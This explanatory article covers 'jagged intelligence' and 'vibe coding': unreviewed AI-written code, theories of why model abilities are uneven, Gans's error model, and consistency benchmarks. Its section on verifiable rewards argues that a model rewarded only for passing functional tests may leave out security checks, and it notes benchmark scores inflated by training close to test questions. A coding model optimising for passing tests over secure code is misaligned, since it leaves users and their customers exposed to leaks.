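# Jagged intelligence, vibe coding and the risks of trusting unreviewed AI-written code

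## What "jagged intelligence" and "vibe coding" mean

Jagged intelligence means that an AI model handles some tasks very well but fails at others that look similar, or easier, to a person. Vibe coding means making software by telling a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text, including computer code) what to build, running the result and asking for changes, without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, popularized both terms, the first in July 2024 and the second in February 2025. Someone who does not read the code relies on the model to have written it correctly, and jaggedness makes it hard to know when that is safe.

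### An uneven profile of abilities

Karpathy, in *Jagged Intelligence*, found it strange that the best models of 2024 could solve complex mathematical problems yet fail at very simple questions. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, a model picked the wrong number. OpenAI's GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models made senseless moves in tic-tac-toe. They could recognize thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers in images but could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

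Karpathy's point was about what one ability lets us infer about another. In people, he wrote, many abilities are closely correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Someone who can do calculus can compare two decimals, so a teacher who has seen the calculus does not check the decimals. That inference fails with a model, and the user often cannot tell in advance which tasks it will do badly. Karpathy (2025) later qualified the contrast in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, where he approved of a drawing that shows human intelligence as jagged too, in a different shape. People are used to the human shape, though, and plan around it without thinking.

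In 2023, before Karpathy's post, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on an experiment with consultants. They meant an uneven boundary between tasks a model can do and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it can't. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick pointed to the paper three minutes after Karpathy's post went up, and that Karpathy soon conceded he might have come across it.

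The best-known failures of 2024 are no longer a good guide to what current models get wrong. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, said that developers had patched the most famous one, counting the letters in "strawberry", and offered a newer example. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. Leading models might recommend walking because it is close, which leaves the car at home. Models of the same generation could reorganize a program of 100,000 lines or discover unknown security holes. Some letter-counting errors also remained. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, reported in June that ChatGPT still miscounted the n's in the days of the week, and that Google's AI Overview found p's in "Google". So a list of known weak spots goes out of date quickly, and a fix for one question is poor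 evidence that models can answer similar ones. Karpathy attributes the unevenness mainly to which tasks a machine can mark automatically during training, and which of those the AI companies choose to work on.

### Code that nobody reads

On 2 February 2025 Karpathy described on X how he had been programming for fun. O'Toole (2025) preserved the text in *Word*. Karpathy worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, and dictated his requests, so he barely touched the keyboard. He accepted every change the model proposed and no longer read the diffs, which list line by line what a change adds and removes. He pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it did not, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and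 described the attitude as one where you "forget that the code even exists".

The post drew about 4.5 million views, according to *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a research review led from the Saudi university KAUST. Within a month, the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, who says he cannot write a line of Python, wrote about apps he had made this way. One suggests a school lunch based on what is in his fridge.

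As the term "vibe coding" spread, people began applying it to any code written with AI help. Simon Willison (2025), a veteran programmer who likes vibe coding and has published more than 80 experiments made with it, was already complaining about this in March in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. He uses the term for building software with a model without reviewing the code it writes. If a person reviews the model's code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, Willison calls that software development. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, also reserves the term for building software without looking at any of the code. Willison says vibe coding should be kept to low-stakes projects, and Fowler recommends it for disposable software whose few users understand the risks.

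In its broad sense, "vibe coding" doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the code. Collins Dictionary made the term its Word of the Year for 2025. Its definition, quoted by Kolirin (2025) in *'Vibe coding' named Collins Dictionary's Word of the Year*, covers any use of AI, prompted in ordinary language, to help write code. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a November survey from Newcastle University, acknowledge Karpathy's original meaning but adopt the wider one, in which the amount of human review varies from tool to tool. Their definition covers both professionals who check every change and people who have never seen a line of code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, calls vibe coding a "suitcase term" because it covers such a wide range of practices.

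The definition matters most when someone quotes a statistic about vibe coding. In an invented company of 100 programmers, ten write all their code by hand, 80 have a model write the code and then read it (AI-assisted programming), and ten have a model write the code and read none of it. Eight of the 80 who read the code let a serious flaw through, as do five of the ten who don't. In the broad sense, which covers everyone who has a model write the code, 90% of the company vibe codes and about 14% of the vibe coders ship a serious flaw. In the strict sense, which covers only those who don't read it, 10% vibe code and half of them ship one.

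*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a Tampere University review of 266 sources, defines the practice at two levels. Under the minimum definition, the developer works mainly in natural language and a model writes and revises the code. The stricter definition adds that the developer does little or no line-by-line reading and accepts or rejects the result mainly by how it behaves. The minimum definition leaves out reading because the sources disagreed about how much of it vibe coding involves. The review's findings about vibe coding may therefore combine evidence from developers who read all the code with evidence from those who read none.

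Michels and colleagues use the strict sense of "vibe coding", in which nobody reads the code. This largely excludes the well-known productivity studies, which mostly measured developers who stay involved and review what the model produces. A speed-up in one of those studies is therefore little evidence about programming with the code unread. The definition also matters for rules about contributions. Michels and colleagues report that the Rust programming-language project has banned "vibecoded" contributions, and a contributor who carefully reviewed a model's work would need to know which sense the project meant. Only the strict sense isolates the cases needed to study what happens when nobody reads the code, but figures collected under the broad sense can still help if it is clear who read the code.

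Karpathy has since separated the two activities himself. On 4 February 2026 he published an anniversary post, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces in full. He called the original a throwaway tweet. Models were weak enough at the time, he recalled, that people mostly vibe coded demos and toys, and it "almost worked". A year later professionals were increasingly programming through coding agents by default, with more oversight and scrutiny. (A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results. Programmers call the software around the model, which supplies its tools, instructions and checks, a harness.)

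Karpathy's favourite name for the professional version was "agentic engineering". He used "agentic" because the programmer directs agents and hardly ever writes code directly, and "engineering" because doing this well is a skill people can learn. The aim is to gain speed without giving up any quality. Fowler has a similar term, "agentic programming", for people who let models write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. Karpathy's wording requires oversight but does not specify how much of the code the overseer reads.

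### How programmers normally check a change

Vibe coders skip part of the process that an ordinary software team follows to change a program. A program consists of text files, called source code, that tell a computer what to do. The team keeps these files in a shared repository, which also records past versions. Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants to add discount codes. She edits her own copy of the files, and her tools produce a diff, which shows what she changed. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her change into the shared version. In the next step, called code review, a colleague reads the diff, asks questions, may ask for corrections, and accepts or rejects the change.

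Small programs called tests also do some of the checking. Each test runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. Functional tests check that the software does what somebody asked for, such as reducing the price of a 50-dollar order to 45 dollars when a 10% discount applies. Security tests check that it resists a particular misuse. For example, a customer who changes the order number in the web address should not be able to see a stranger's order. If the customer can see it, the shop's software has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. The software could pass every functional test and still have this vulnerability. After review and testing, the team releases the new version, or "deploys" it, to the computers that customers connect to.

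Karpathy's 2025 routine leaves out most of the usual checks on code. Someone working alone has no second reader, and someone who clicks "Accept All" doesn't read the changes either. The only checks left are running the program and looking for error messages, which appear only when the program fails in a way the computer can detect. An online shop may show customers each other's orders without producing any error message.

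### Six levels of autonomy

Jha and colleagues sort coding tools into six levels, according to what the agent may do without permission and what a person still has to approve.

| Level | What the agent does | What the human still approves |
|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Each suggestion, before it goes in |
| L1, guided generation | Writes a piece of code on request | Whether to copy the piece into the project |
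| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the repository and proposes edits to several files | Each set of changes, as a diff |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs outside software | Individual commands or risky steps |
| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits work unattended | The finished result, such as a pull request or a deployed app |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvements on its own | The agent's policies, and exceptions to them |

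Jha and colleagues single out the steps to L3 and L4 as important for security. At L3 the agent begins to act as well as propose, so a mistake can do damage on the programmer's own machine or on the server that assembles the software. At L4 nobody approves the intermediate steps, and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it. The levels describe ways of working, so the same agent is at L2 when it asks about each change and at L4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

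Approving code is different from reading it, however. Karpathy was working at roughly L2 in February 2025. The editor showed him every diff, and he nominally approved them all. A programmer who leaves an L4 agent running overnight and reviews its pull request line by line the next morning is not vibe coding in the strict sense. At higher levels, each request for approval covers more code, from about a line at L0 to possibly an entire application at L4. Reading an entire application properly takes serious work.

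### Finding the weak spots

Because a jagged model is much more reliable at some tasks than others, ten good results are little evidence that it will succeed at a different task. Somebody has to find its weak spots, and reading the code it writes is one way to do that.

In a 2026 talk, Karpathy gave an example from MenuGen, an app he had built that takes a photo of a restaurant menu and adds pictures of the dishes. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service. His agent tried to match purchases to accounts by comparing email addresses. This works for anyone who uses the same address for both, but a customer who used two different addresses could pay and receive nothing. Someone testing the app with a single address would not notice the bug, but someone reading the code could spot it if they knew that payments should be tied to a permanent user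 ID. Reading the code this way requires an understanding of programming, which many vibe coders lack.

People who understand the code are also reading less of it. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software that other people depend on. He expects an agent to get routine jobs right, such as fetching records from a database and sending them to a web page. He compares this to using a service built by another team in the same company, where a developer reads the instructions and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. The comparison still makes him uneasy, because a team has a reputation to lose and a model cannot be accountable for its work. He also fears that each time a model succeeds without review, he becomes more likely to trust one at the wrong moment.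 Jagged intelligence lends this fear some support, because a model's successes on routine jobs do not show which other jobs it will get wrong.

Tidy documentation and thorough tests no longer reassure him much either, now that an agent can produce both in half an hour. He would rather know that somebody has used the program every day for two weeks. With enough customers, two weeks of use would probably expose the email fault in MenuGen. It would be less likely to expose the flaw in the shop that leaks strangers' orders, because ordinary customers do not edit order numbers.

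## Theories of why capability is uneven and why averages mislead

Researchers have several explanations for why a model that solves hard problems fails at easy ones. Most concern training, the process that gives a model its abilities, and which abilities it neglects. The economist Joshua Gans instead takes the unevenness as given and calculates how much a user loses by knowing only how good the model is on average.

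### Models improve where a machine can mark the work

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in *The Yale Review*, Melanie Mitchell (2026) describes how training sets them. The network receives a passage with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the real next word more probable. Later stages teach the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, partly by having people choose the best of several answers.

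In 2025 AI companies greatly expanded another stage of training, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a training signal that a machine can compute. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task many times, a program marks the attempts without a person having to read them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Karpathy wrote that December that this stage accounted for most of the year's progress and had used computing power originally meant for the first stage.

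Karpathy had already drawn a general rule from this in *Verifiability*, a short post of November 2025. He argued that ordinary programming automates what people can specify, while training automates what they can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt ("resettable"), make a great many attempts ("efficient") and have an automatic process score each one ("rewardable"). A chess puzzle meets all three conditions, but a wedding speech meets none, since there is one wedding and no program can measure whether the guests were moved. For tasks like the speech, a model depends on whatever carries over from its other practice, or on imitating human examples. Karpathy expected creative work, strategy and anything that mixes real-world knowledge with common sense to lag behind.

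However, models evidently do well at an easily marked task only if an AI company also puts it into training. A few lines of code can count the r's in "barrier" or compare 9.11 with 9.9, so both tasks are ideal for practice, but the models of 2024 failed at them.

Karpathy has since added training attention to verifiability in his explanation of jaggedness, according to a summary of a 2026 talk that MarketNews reposted. The notes *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* give chess as his example. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, reportedly because OpenAI had added chess data to the first stage of training, although the rules of chess had been just as easy to check before. He also expects companies to build more practice tasks for skills that are worth money.

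This addition lets the account explain the failures but also makes it harder to refute. Whenever a model does badly at a task that a machine can mark, defenders of the account can reply that nobody trained the model on that task, and outsiders seldom know what a company trained its model on. The account is more informative when it predicts which broad kinds of work will improve fastest.

Companies can also train models on synthetic data, meaning examples that a computer generates. Breunig (2025), in *2025 in Review*, credits synthetic data with giving models new abilities, but thinks it also shapes what kind of abilities they gain. A plausible reason is that a company can generate a million arithmetic problems with correct answers, but can't do the same for sound judgements about whom to hire.

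This also limits what people can learn from a test score. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and nearly all of them have answers that a machine can mark. That lets a company build practice tasks close to the benchmark's questions and raise the score with little effect on other tasks, which is why Karpathy lost trust in benchmarks during 2025.

### What this predicts about code

Code suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can restart a programming task in seconds, run the result and compare its output with the right answer. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, names maths and code as the typical domains for verifiable rewards. But it is much easier to check whether a program does what somebody asked than whether it is safe.

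A functional test needs only an example of correct behaviour, such as the right price for a discounted order. To be secure, code must withstand everything an attacker might try, including attacks the tester never thought of. An online shop that passes a security test for altered order numbers may still have many other vulnerabilities.

Suppose a model writes code for an online shop during training and earns a reward for each functional test its code passes. A version that leaks orders earns as much as one that protects them, so this reward doesn't make the safe version more likely. If the protective code sometimes breaks a feature, the reward may even favour leaving it out.

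Karpathy's account therefore suggests that, as models improve, the share of AI-written programs that work should rise faster than the share that are also secure. The gap should be smaller for flaws that a machine can recognize in almost any program, such as pasting a user's text straight into a database command, and larger for violations of rules specific to one application, such as who may see which order. If companies start rewarding models in training for passing security tests, the gap should shrink for the flaws those tests cover. Researchers can check these predictions by running functional and security tests on the same generated programs.

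By contrast, success at breaking into software is easy to check, because the attacker either gets the secret file or doesn't. A model could therefore become very good at finding security holes in other people's code while still leaving some in its own.

Vibe coders judge a program by running it, which is roughly how the model's code was checked during training. If the account is right, they are least likely to notice the same flaws that training is least likely to remove.

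### Tokens, bodies and a limited budget

Letter counting also has a more mundane explanation, which is that a model does not receive text letter by letter. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. "Barrier" may become one token or two, but in either case the input does not show its three r's. The model has to learn the spelling from other evidence in its training, a little like someone who has often heard a word but never seen it written. This could also explain trouble with spelling or rhyme. It does not explain why a model recommended walking in the car wash question, which involves no letter counting.

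Mitchell argues that people are curious and look for information, intervene in the world to see what happens, and care about the consequences. A language model has no body, sense of itself or desires, and it learned by passively predicting text. She infers that any picture of the world it has formed is unlike ours, and she takes its bizarre mistakes as evidence. Someone who has driven a dirty car to a car wash, for example, is unlikely to forget that the car needs to be there.

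Other researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from text alone. Mitchell quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2023 that a network has to learn about the world, including people's hopes and motivations, to predict their words accurately. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence. Sutskever still thinks today's models generalize much worse than people, so the two sides agree on that weakness.

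Mitchell's argument is a poor guide to where models fail, because a model also has no body when it proves a theorem. Missing drives and experience may explain why its errors look so strange to us, but not why it fails at some tasks and not others. "Passive" also describes some models less well than others. A coding agent runs commands and sees the results, and training with verifiable rewards lets a model try things and learn from what happens, though in a very narrow environment.

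Mitchell and Karpathy would probably expect different results from further training. If lack of practice is the main problem, companies can fix weak areas one at a time, and failures should become rare in any area they work on. If Mitchell is right, new failures should keep appearing wherever a question departs from what the model has practised. The record so far fits both views, since developers patched the strawberry question but other counting errors remained.

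Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a budget divided among skills. Each training step pushes the weights in a direction that improves some skills more than others. Every skill is assigned a share of each push, and the shares add up to one. The budget is the total push over the whole training run. If the budget is 100 units, split 80 to one skill and 20 to another, raising the first to 90 leaves the second with 10.

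They define jaggedness as the variance of the improvements across skills, and set out to prove that unequal shares of training produce unequal improvements. The proof holds if training favours the same skill throughout. But their theorem overlooks the case where training favours one skill early and another later, which can make the improvements equal even though the total shares are not.

The trade-off also depends on how the skills are related. Practice at tracing what a program does might help a model write both working code and secure code, so training for the first skill would also improve the second. Shu and Wei call this positive coupling. With negative coupling, training one skill damages the other. So a limited training budget does not by itself mean that training a model more on writing working code will make its code less secure.

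Much of this is simple arithmetic, since shares of a fixed total cannot all rise. Shu and Wei report no experiments, and they admit that there is no single correct way to divide ability into skills, but they do make testable predictions. Uneven shares early in training should predict uneven skills later, and should do so better than model size does. A larger model trained on the same narrow goal should improve but stay uneven. Adding a goal for a neglected skill should revive it, but may weaken the model's best skills.

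### A small network that learned only what it needed

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment on networks small enough to examine completely. The networks learned to predict a simple game. Each round shows a board with four masses, each in one of five slots, and the masses in each slot are added together. Only the sum in slot 1 matters. A high sum turns a hidden switch on, a low sum turns it off, and a sum in between leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds of a low, middle or high sum in slot 1 on the next board. To predict those odds, a network has to work out the slot 1 sum and remember whether the switch is on.

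Tsiokos trained three networks on the prediction alone, then fitted each with a probe, a simple program that estimates a quantity from the network's internal numbers. Before training, the probe read each sum correctly on 24–37% of boards. After training, it read the sum in slot 1 correctly on 97–98% of boards and the others on only 5–10%. A more powerful probe still read the unneeded sums about 38% of the time, down from roughly 60%, so training had made this information harder to extract but had not necessarily erased it. When Tsiokos changed the game so that any slot could matter, all five sums became readable on 88–95% of boards.

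The networks had not mastered the game, although their average error made it look as if they had. That error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. But Tsiokos also constructed sequences of one high or low board followed by up to eight middling ones. On the worst of these, the predictions were off by about 25 percentage points, which is how wrong a network would be if it had the switch in the wrong position. A crude predictor that ignored all earlier boards was off by only about 19 points in its own worst case.

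In a later round of the study, three networks misread 473 boards. In 433 of these, the first sum was close to a cutoff, where a slightly different sum would put the board in another category. Adding more examples near the cutoffs did not reliably fix the errors, so a shortage of such examples may not fully explain them.

Other comparisons kept the training data identical, so gaps in the data cannot explain their results. Some networks had learned to calculate the sums, but the part that made the prediction did not receive them. Connecting it to the sums cut misreads by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Tsiokos also supplied the exact sums in two formats. Three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 of 24,435 boards when every possible value had a separate input, and 317, 121 and 10 when the same sums were written as fractions. The format made a difference even when no information was missing, which slightly supports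 the token explanation, although the game contained no text.

The networks could also lose something they had learned. Tsiokos took networks that calculated all the sums perfectly and trained them further on the prediction alone. After a single training step, they got all five sums right on only 13, 2 and 11 boards out of a sample of 128.

Each of these networks had about 40,000 weights, and GPT-3 had more than four million times as many. Tsiokos used one family of games and three networks per condition. A large language model also trains on a huge variety of text, in which few things are as plainly irrelevant as slots 2 to 5. The experiment shows that a network can become uneven because of what its training goal requires, and that a low average error can hide this, but not how often this happens in large models. To study that, researchers would have to find something that matters in only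 some of a large model's tasks, such as who owns a record in a database, and test whether the model keeps track of it only when training has rewarded that.

### Why users meet more errors than the average gap suggests

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (January 2026), Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points, the AI has the right answer. These points fall at random with density λ, so the gaps between them average 1/λ. With two points per metre, for example, the average gap is half a metre.

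Between known points the model has to guess. Gans assumes that the true answer wanders randomly along the line (a Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers but even a small move can change the answer. The best guess is then a straight line between the two known answers. At a distance d from the left end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error of the guess is

d(X − d) / X.

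This is zero at both ends of the gap and rises to X/4 in the middle. For a task at a random position in the gap, the mean of d is X/2 and the mean of d² is X²/3. The mean error in the gap is therefore

(X · X/2 − X²/3) / X = X/2 − X/3 = X/6.

It is tempting to put in the average gap, 1/λ, and conclude that a user faces an average error of 1/(6λ). But long gaps contain more tasks than short ones, so a random task is more likely to fall into a long gap. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. To find the average gap around a random task, one weights each gap by its length, which amounts to dividing the mean of X² by the mean of X. For randomly placed points the mean of X² is 2/λ², and so the answer is

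(2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ.

The typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. Dividing that length by 6 gives an expected error of 1/(3λ), double the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap.

Gans then asks when someone who cannot see the gaps should use the model at all. In his setup, an answer is worth 1 minus its error divided by a tolerance, q, and doing without the model is worth 0. Using the model for everything is worthwhile if q is at least 1/(3λ), where λ is the number of known points per unit of length. If λ is 1 and q is 0.25, the user should expect an error of about 0.33 and so should not use the model. The tempting calculation gives an error of about 0.17, which makes the model look acceptable.

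People tolerate more mistakes when the mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, which is why throwaway weekend projects suit vibe coding better than an online shop. Their tolerance also depends on the alternative. A professional could write the program by hand, while someone who cannot program may have to do without it, and so has more to gain from an unreliable model. That reasoning is sound only if the person deciding also bears the harm from the mistakes. When a shop leaks its customers' orders, much of the harm falls on the customers.

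Gans illustrates the paradox with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. Long spans sag and are dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A walker who will accept no more than 6 metres on average would be wrong to trust the engineer's figure.

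If the number of supports doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4. The bridge is much safer, and the cautious walker should now cross. But 80% of the walker's distance is still on the long spans, and the walker's average is still 1.36 times the engineer's. Gans uses this to argue that surprising failures persist as models improve because more knowledge shortens all the gaps but leaves them as unequal as before, relative to their average.

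If a builder can add only one support to each 10-metre stretch of the original bridge, putting it in the middle of the long span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and cuts the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres. Putting it in the middle of the short span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres and cuts the walker's average only to 6.6. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres either way. If an AI company's benchmark works like the engineer's average, improving a strength helps the score as much as fixing a serious weakness.

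### What changes when the user can see the gaps

In Gans's model, a user who knows the AI's expected error on each task uses it only where that error is within tolerance and handles the rest another way. This selective use always has some value, even when the AI is too unreliable to use without knowing its expected error on each task.

When the tolerance is exactly 1/(3λ), a user who cannot see the model's gaps gains nothing on average from using it. By Gans's formulas, a user who can see the gaps would give the model about 61% of tasks and get about a third of the value of a perfect model. The first user gains nothing because large errors on the remaining tasks cancel the benefit from that 61%.

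Reading the code and testing it each give a programmer only a partial view of the gaps. Gans notes that the value of an imperfect signal falls between that of no information and that of full information, depending on how noisy the signal is.

Many models now offer a slower reasoning mode that costs more and makes fewer errors. Gans assumes that reasoning helps most in long gaps but cannot reduce errors below a certain floor. Users who could tell well enough how hard each task is for the model would use the quick mode for easy tasks and pay for reasoning only on moderately hard ones. They would avoid the hardest tasks if the error floor were too high for their purposes. Users who cannot tell have to choose one mode for everything.

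People can also learn where the gaps are through experience. Gans expects this to be quick in a narrow routine with fixed templates and slow in open-ended work, where tasks differ in many ways at once. His theorem caps how much uncertainty can remain after a given number of checks. It therefore guarantees a minimum pace of learning and does not prove that learning must be slow, although he calls it a speed limit. The theorem also assumes that the user deliberately tests the least familiar tasks and finds out, at least roughly, how well the model did. A user who builds many programs but never discovers that they leak data learns nothing about that gap.

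Experience can also make people too cautious. If users avoid tasks that a model once failed, they never see that a newer version has become good at them. Gans assumes here that no update makes a model worse at anything, but Tsiokos's networks lost an exact skill in a single training step, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### How far Gans's result depends on its assumptions

Gans has not fitted the model to data from any real AI system. Its exact numbers depend on some strong assumptions, including that tasks lie along a line. Real tasks differ in many ways at once, and the formulas X/6 and 1/(3λ) hold only in one dimension. The paradox also holds in more dimensions. If known points divide a map into regions of different sizes, a random location is more likely to be in a large region.

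The assumption that knowledge is placed randomly is stronger. For other arrangements, Gans calculates the user's error by multiplying the tempting error, 1/(6λ), by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Perfectly regular spacing has a CV of 0, so the user's error equals the tempting error. Random spacing has a CV of 1, which doubles it. The bridge has a CV of 0.6, which gives the factor of 1.36. If Karpathy is right that AI companies concentrate training on a few kinds of work, real knowledge may be clumpier than random, and a CV of 2 would make the user's error five times the tempting error.

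People's requests also cluster, though Gans assumes that they spread evenly along the line. Programmers ask for login pages and sorting functions far more often than for anything unusual, and training data probably contains many examples of both. Suppose someone spends 90% of their time on the bridge's 2-metre spans. The average span underfoot is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 metres, well below the engineer's average of 5, which is too pessimistic for this user. Whether users meet more errors than an average suggests therefore depends on how well their tasks match the AI's strengths, which we cannot learn from Gans's model.

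The discrepancy between benchmark and experience also arises only if the benchmark gives every gap equal weight, however many tasks the gap contains. Some benchmarks may do something like this, for instance by including one question per topic. A benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as real use would include the long gaps as often as users meet them, so its average error would match theirs. Gans recommends this kind of sampling as a remedy. The paradox is an argument against badly weighted averages, and it doesn't imply that every benchmark overstates the model's ability.

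Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability for other reasons. Mitchell points out that GPT-4 did very well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had already seen the earlier ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. A network that classified skin lesions in photographs had partly learned to look for rulers, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one. A better sample of questions would not necessarily expose either problem, since new photographs from the same doctors, for example, would still include rulers.

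Even a perfectly sampled, uncontaminated benchmark gives only an average. Two models could both score 90% if one fails on a random tenth of the tasks and the other always fails on one kind of task that makes up a tenth of the benchmark. A user who knows the second model's weakness can avoid nearly all its errors, but a user who doesn't, and who mostly needs that kind of task, will get wrong answers most of the time.

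## Benchmarks that measure unevenness

In an ordinary benchmark, a model answers each question once, and its score is the share it gets right, called single-try accuracy or pass@1. That score does not show whether the model would get the same questions right again. To measure this consistent accuracy, researchers repeat each question or vary it slightly, and count only the cases in which every answer is right. Another way to expose a model's unevenness is to test it on tasks that nearly everyone finds easy and see which ones it fails.

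### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) combines both methods. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The new exam, released in November, has 544 elementary prompts, some with pictures. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

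Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts showing newly released models making silly mistakes. They used these and a trial set of 500 prompts to list 23 basic abilities, then wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable by common sense or by looking, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. A model also had to have already answered it incorrectly. In May and June 2026, they asked each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI every candidate question four times, and discarded a question if all 20 answers were right.

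The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, in 20 categories. Each family consists of an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers.

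Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools. The best five had a single-try accuracy of 96–98%, but got only 85.8% of families entirely right on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%. The models could do practically all of these tasks, but not every time. When at least one success in four attempts was enough, all of the top five scored 100% and even the weakest model scored nearly 99%.

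Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the exam, and that a seed question was kept only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly. The best models beat the average rater on single-try accuracy. The raters' 90.8% is not comparable with the models' 85.8%, which requires 16 right answers.

### The arithmetic of repeated success

If each answer is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is pⁿ. Even a small error rate therefore makes a long run of right answers unlikely.

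| Chance that one answer is right | 4 in a row | 16 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% | 5% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

The last column applies to long jobs, such as an agent working on a program, where a hundred steps may all have to be right. The formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes, as coding agents often do when a test fails.

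If a model were 97% accurate and its errors were independent, it would answer a single prompt correctly four times in a row 89% of the time, and every prompt in a family correctly all four times 61% of the time. The leaders did the latter for 85.8% of families, so their errors are not independent. A model that answers all 544 prompts four times and gets 3% of the answers wrong makes about 65 errors. If those errors were scattered at random, about 52 of the 136 families would contain at least one. Only about 19 of the leaders' families did, so those families averaged between three and four errors each.

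One would expect a jagged model's errors to cluster like this. But even on its weak spots, the model makes only three or four errors in 16 and is right about four times in five. Someone who tried such a question once would probably see a correct answer and conclude that the model could handle it.

Models that can solve similar numbers of problems may still differ a good deal in consistency. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) asked each model 161 questions about scientific images three times. The models got similar numbers of questions right at least once, but the top scorers were much more likely to get them right again. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, answering 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times.

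### Questions chosen because a model had failed them

The exam contains only questions whose seeds a model had already answered wrongly, so the leading models' 3% error rate on it doesn't apply to easy questions in general. If 50 of 1,000 easy questions got through the filter, and a new model got 3% of those 50 wrong and none of the other 950, its error rate on all 1,000 would be 0.15%, a twentieth of its rate on the exam. The real ratio depends on how many questions the filter would discard.

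Some questions also pass the filter by luck. If each answer to a question has a 1% chance of being wrong, at least one of 20 answers will be wrong about 18% of the time. The filter would then count the question as a weak spot, even though about 99% of answers to it are right.

The filter also makes comparisons between models less reliable. It selected for the weaknesses of five models from spring 2026, so it could not account for any new weaknesses in later models. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months, and part of that progress may come from the choice of questions. Two of the five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's, which may have given OpenAI's later models a slight advantage.

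The exam is better evidence that the best models have weak spots than of how common those weak spots are. They seem to be mostly in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

### Pictures that need more than one look

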